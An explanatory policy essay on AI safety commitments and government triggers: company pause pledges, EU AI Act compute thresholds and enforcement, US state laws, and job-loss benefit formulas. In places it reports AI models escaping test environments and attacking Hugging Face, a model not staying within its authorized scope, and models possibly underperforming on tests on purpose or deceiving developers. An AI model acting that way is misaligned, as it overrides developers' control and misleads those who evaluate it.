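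OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI may have been applying its framework, which requires adequate safeguards before a Critical model's release and lists a model's obedience to instructions among them. But OpenAI had released the earlier Astra at the Critical level, so the level alone can't explain why it held this one back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the checks the company now makes from training to release.

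By Anthropic's own account, no threshold or incident triggered its latest delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 30 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

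Outsiders have little way to check this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October. The newsletter accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

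Some of the new internal rules look more like triggers than the original frameworks did. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff are therefore expected to pause if they are still unsure, whereas an unclear result on a capability test leads to more discussion. Anthropic has adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies.

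These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop on its own. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a rival to do the same. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and safeguards for much more dangerous models might take years. Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

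### A later self or a rival

In the flood plain example, the government's problem is its own later decision to build levees. Anthropic says its problem is that other companies may carry on while it waits. A promise can help with both problems, but under different conditions.

Suppose two companies are each developing a dangerous model and can pause or continue. The chance of a disaster is 2 percent if both pause, 8 percent if one continues and 10 percent if both do. Each company counts a disaster as a loss of 100. If only one continues, it gains an advantage worth L and the other loses the same amount. The first company's expected losses are as follows.

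| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 2 | 8 + L |
| Company continues | 8 − L | 10 |

If L is below 2, the company should pause regardless of what its rival does. If L is between 2 and 6, it should pause only if the rival pauses too. If L is above 6, it does better by continuing whether or not the rival pauses, although both companies would be better off if both paused.

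In the middle range, a believable promise to pause is valuable even without conditions. With L at 4, a rival that trusts the promise loses 2 if it pauses and 4 if it continues, so it pauses. Anthropic hoped for something like this when it wrote of starting a "race to the top". With L at 7, the same rival would lose only 1 by continuing, so it would continue, and the company that promised to pause would fall behind without stopping the race.

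Whether a rival would also stop depends as much on how dangerous it thinks the work is as on how much it stands to gain by continuing. If it thinks a disaster is nearly impossible, it will continue for even a small advantage. Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge makes sense if it expects such a rival. If its rivals instead see a moderate risk, it may have given up a promise that could have led them to stop too. Rivals quickly copied Anthropic's policy, but this is only weak evidence that they see a moderate risk, because publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work.

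Time inconsistency doesn't disappear when there are rivals. If L is 7, two companies might agree to pause together, but each would have a reason to cheat. A company's own temptation to break its promise also grows over time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause over models that did not yet exist, but a pause now would delay products and revenue. Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could delay both, according to Tech Trenches. Similarly, in Barro and Gordon's model, reputation is least able to hold a government to its promise when breaking it is most valuable.

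### New information or weakened resolve

A company may drop a promise because it has learned something or because it no longer wants to make the sacrifices the promise requires. Anthropic can point to real discoveries: its test results were less clear than it had expected, and ASL-3 turned out to be manageable, while the highest levels of security looked out of reach for one company. Keeping a rule that nobody could follow would not have made its models safer.

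Competition is a weaker excuse because it was foreseeable. Karnofsky discussed it in 2024 and suggested an escape clause for it. Anthropic changed the promise to prepare for a conflict between safety and competition before that conflict had forced a choice, and wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The change can be read as honest, since a promise the company did not expect to keep would have misled people, or as a way to avoid the one situation in which keeping the promise would have hurt the company.

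The direction of a company's revisions is a rough test of whether it is only learning, since learning should sometimes show that its rules were too loose. Anthropic did add thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and version 3.0 added published risk reports every three to six months. But it loosened the parts that most limited its freedom, giving up first the tests fixed in advance, then the detailed lists of safeguards for future levels, and then the general duty to pause. This pattern suggests that learning wasn't the only cause, though a company that was only learning might also have to abandon precise rules first in a young field with poor tests.

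A company could make the two explanations easier to tell apart by stating beforehand what evidence would justify loosening a rule and letting someone else judge whether that evidence exists. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, but outsiders cannot delay a change.

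### Judging today's models by yesterday's standards

One response to shifting promises is the retroactive if-then commitment. Its supporters want companies to act as if they had signed the commitment a careful person would have written in 2020, before anyone had a product to protect. Such a person might well have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Supporters argue that models have now done these things, or come close enough, and that companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

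The proposal shows the danger of people getting used to each warning sign as it arrives and moving the threshold to the next one. It also treats a result that might have crossed the threshold as having crossed it, so uncertainty counts against the developer.

But nobody actually wrote the commitment in 2020, so its supporters have to choose the thresholds now, knowing which ones would be crossed. Early thresholds can also be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level it had chosen did not require stricter safeguards, and used it to trigger further tests instead. Anyone applying a retroactive rule would still have to distinguish corrections like this from excuses, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

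The condition for ending the pause may be impossible to meet, because safety researchers disagree about so much. In Kydland and Prescott's theory, a promise changes how others act while they expect it to be kept, and a retroactive promise comes too late to do that. It may be most useful as a check. A company could be asked to publish the thresholds it would have accepted three years earlier and explain each one it has since passed without stopping.

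### Tests run by the company that made the promise

All of these commitments depend on the company's own measurements. A bank that values its own loans has a similar advantage, but accounting rules limit its choices and supervisors can inspect its books. An AI company chooses the tests, decides how hard to look for hidden abilities and interprets unclear results, and it may lose money if it finds that a model has reached the set capability level. By Lengwiler and Orphanides' standard, these commitments hardly count as rules, because the public can't verify them.

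Even honest testers can underestimate a model. OpenAI treats any single test as showing the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Its framework also considers that a model might deliberately underperform on a test. In that case, OpenAI would find a better way to test the model or assume a high estimate of its real ability.

Outside testers could reduce the conflict of interest. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important parts. In both cases the company chooses the reviewers. The reviewers can make a misleading result harder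 to hide, but management still decides whether to stop.

Another option is a simpler indicator such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Companies could compare scores if they agreed on the text and the method of counting. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and it suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

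A model's perplexity would be harder to dispute than whether an amateur could build a weapon. But perplexity is a less direct measure of potential harm, as OpenAI partly acknowledges by proposing to combine it with other tests. Two models with the same perplexity could differ in how well they attack computers or how reliably they follow instructions. Unreliable instruction-following, rather than too little or too much general ability, reportedly kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

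## Triggers for government action on AI

AI companies tie their promises to judgments about what a model can do, but the European Union's AI Act uses a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The model's provider (the company that offers it) must then test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model from attackers. Passing the threshold does not in itself oblige the provider to stop training or delay a release.

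The AI Act mostly binds providers, whereas the 1991 American bank law binds supervisors. If a provider doesn't comply, the Act leaves the European Commission, the EU's executive, to decide how to respond.

### Counting to 10²⁵

Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is fairly easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. The provider can check the estimate against its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

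The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to make this estimate before the main training run. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. Later training by the same provider counts towards the total, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

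A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. It may try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk and not as proof that there is none.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

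| Situation | What the law requires | What the Commission decides |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes 10²⁵ | The provider notifies the Commission and takes on the extra duties | Whether to ask questions or test the model |
| The provider contests the presumption | The duties continue; the Commission must reject weak arguments | Whether the arguments are weak |
| The provider fails to notify | The duties apply anyway | Whether to designate the model and fine the provider |
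| A model below 10²⁵ looks dangerous | No extra duties until the Commission designates it | Whether to designate it |
| The threshold is out of date | The Commission must change it "when necessary" | When a change is necessary |

### A loose measure of danger

The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when they explain a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, which helps to identify general-purpose models. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations exceeds that threshold but isn't a general-purpose model, because it can only transcribe speech.

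Training compute can also understate the danger, because it doesn't measure how many people a model reaches or its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks for either reason.

A fixed compute threshold can produce both more missed alarms and more false alarms over time. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 could be matched with 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the presumption would not cover the newer model. Meanwhile, as companies buy more chips, more models with unremarkable abilities pass 10²⁵.

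American stock exchanges had a similar problem when they based their trading halts on point drops in the Dow, and solved it by switching to percentages. The EU could likewise set its threshold at, say, a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. But a provider would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. A relative threshold would also not cover small models that become more dangerous through better methods.

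The law tries to deal with this by making the Commission update the threshold, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty, but the number was still 10²⁵ in the text as of July 27, 2026. The standard for "high impact capabilities" rises as the most advanced models improve, because a model must match or exceed them to meet it. A provider whose model has fallen far behind therefore has grounds to contest the presumption.

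A loose indicator is probably good enough for the duties it triggers. A false alarm means some testing and paperwork for a company that can afford a very large training run, which is much less harmful than missing a dangerous model. The same indicator would be a poor trigger for a ban on release.

Providers also choose how much compute to use, whereas no single trader controls a share index. A provider could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid the duties. The Commission could still designate the model, but the duties would start only when it told the provider of its decision.

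### Questions before penalties

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A week earlier, an amending law had postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The office can inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for poor safeguards is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

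The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

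In September, after models had broken out of their test environments, a European Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was building its own secure facilities to test models, so it wouldn't have to rely on what companies told it.

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI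 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. In October, some news reports had already called the inquiry an investigation.

The law may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the incidents happened during testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

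Both sides can find support in the Commission's guidelines. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the guidelines quote, excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the guidelines also say a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and that providers must manage its risks from then on. If the official is right, the rules would start to apply to some models only after they had escaped, too late to prevent the first harm.

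Three months of questions is weak evidence of forbearance, since the Commission had only just gained its powers and needs facts before it can penalize anyone. But there are reasons to expect caution. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office's AI safety unit has just over 40 people. The Trump administration has also criticized the EU's digital rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, and the largest providers are American. No deadline forces the Commission to move from questions to an inspection or a fine, whereas American bank supervisors generally have 90 days to close a critically undercapitalized bank.

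### State laws and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The California law has a second trigger, a "critical safety incident". A developer has 15 days to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

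In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's break-in at another company that injures nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State officials must review the reports they receive, but the law does not require anyone to stop a model. The attorney general may sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

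At the federal level, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
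- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

These controls are supposed to operate all the time, so the Accord is closer to a standing buffer than to a trigger. It sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, no common method of testing and no requirement for a government-appointed auditor. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee is supposed to get it fixed, but no official has to act if the committee fails to do so. A federal "Super Intelligence Force", announced on October 4, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

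### Paying people when AI takes jobs

Some proposals would tie income support or new taxes to economic damage from AI instead of to the models themselves. In a 2025 policy paper, Anthropic sorted possible responses by the severity of the disruption, and its ideas for the more serious cases included taxes on computing. Such a list becomes a trigger only if someone adds numerical thresholds between the cases. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) went further, proposing temporary extra benefits that would start automatically when measures of job displacement passed preset thresholds and phase out as conditions improved.

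Job displacement from AI is hard to measure. One possible indicator is the gap between employment growth in the jobs most exposed to AI and in all other jobs. Extra benefits could start when growth in exposed jobs falls 3 percentage points behind within a year. If 400,000 of 10 million exposed jobs disappeared, a fall of 4 percent, while other employment grew by 1 percent, the gap would be 5 points and the benefits would start.

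But suppose 4 million of the exposed jobs are at software and advertising firms that hired too many people when borrowing was cheap. Without AI, those firms would have cut 8 percent of their jobs, or 320,000, and the other 6 million exposed jobs would have grown by 1 percent, or 60,000. Exposed employment would still have fallen by 2.6 percent, leaving a gap of 3.6 points. The trigger would have fired even if AI had eliminated no jobs, and in this example AI caused only 140,000 of the losses. In a real economy nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI, so officials would have to estimate it while people waited for money.

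The same indicator can miss real losses. If AI reduced employment by 3 percent in both groups, the gap would not change. Asking employers wouldn't solve the problem either. A company that would owe a tax for replacing workers has a reason to deny that AI was involved, while one with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient.

The simplest trigger for income support would ignore the cause of unemployment, since someone who has lost a job needs money whether the reason was AI or a recession. The ordinary unemployment rate could then be the indicator, but a trigger designed for recessions may miss a slow rise. If unemployment rose by 0.04 percentage points every month, the Sahm rule's reading would settle at 0.48, just below its threshold of 0.5. The rule would never trigger, even though unemployment would be more than 1.4 points higher after three years.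 A second threshold, based on the level of unemployment or its rise over several years, would detect such a rise.

The cause matters more for a tax, because a special tax on AI companies is hard to justify if a rise in interest rates caused the layoffs. The cause also affects how long help should last, because a worker whose occupation is disappearing may need retraining more than a few extra weeks of benefits.

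### Deciding now or waiting

Laws take a long time to become usable. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only after another year. If the EU had passed the same law the day after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, enforcement would have begun in 2028. Because the law already existed, the Commission could send its first binding questions within weeks of that attack.

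Agreeing early also lets people bargain before anyone knows exactly who will lose. A company gives up little by accepting a threshold when none of its models are near it, but it will fight a new rule that would delay a finished product. An income support formula agreed in advance would spare laid-off workers from waiting while legislators argued over whether AI had caused the layoffs.

The case for waiting is that early rules may specify the wrong indicator or the wrong remedy. A compute threshold can be out of date within a few years, and nobody has much experience of what works once a model is out of control or an occupation shrinks quickly. A government that commits to a large payment or a ban on release could choose badly and then face opposition to changing the rule from the people who benefit from it.

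This objection is much weaker for actions that do little harm if the alarm is false. Governments can already require notification, outside testing and prompt incident reports, and set extra weeks of unemployment benefits by formula. They have better reason to wait before tying a ban or a new tax to a numerical threshold. They could also make a threshold expire after a few years to force a review, but if it lapsed before legislators agreed on a replacement, no rule would apply while they bargained. Keeping the old threshold in force until they adopt a new one would be safer.
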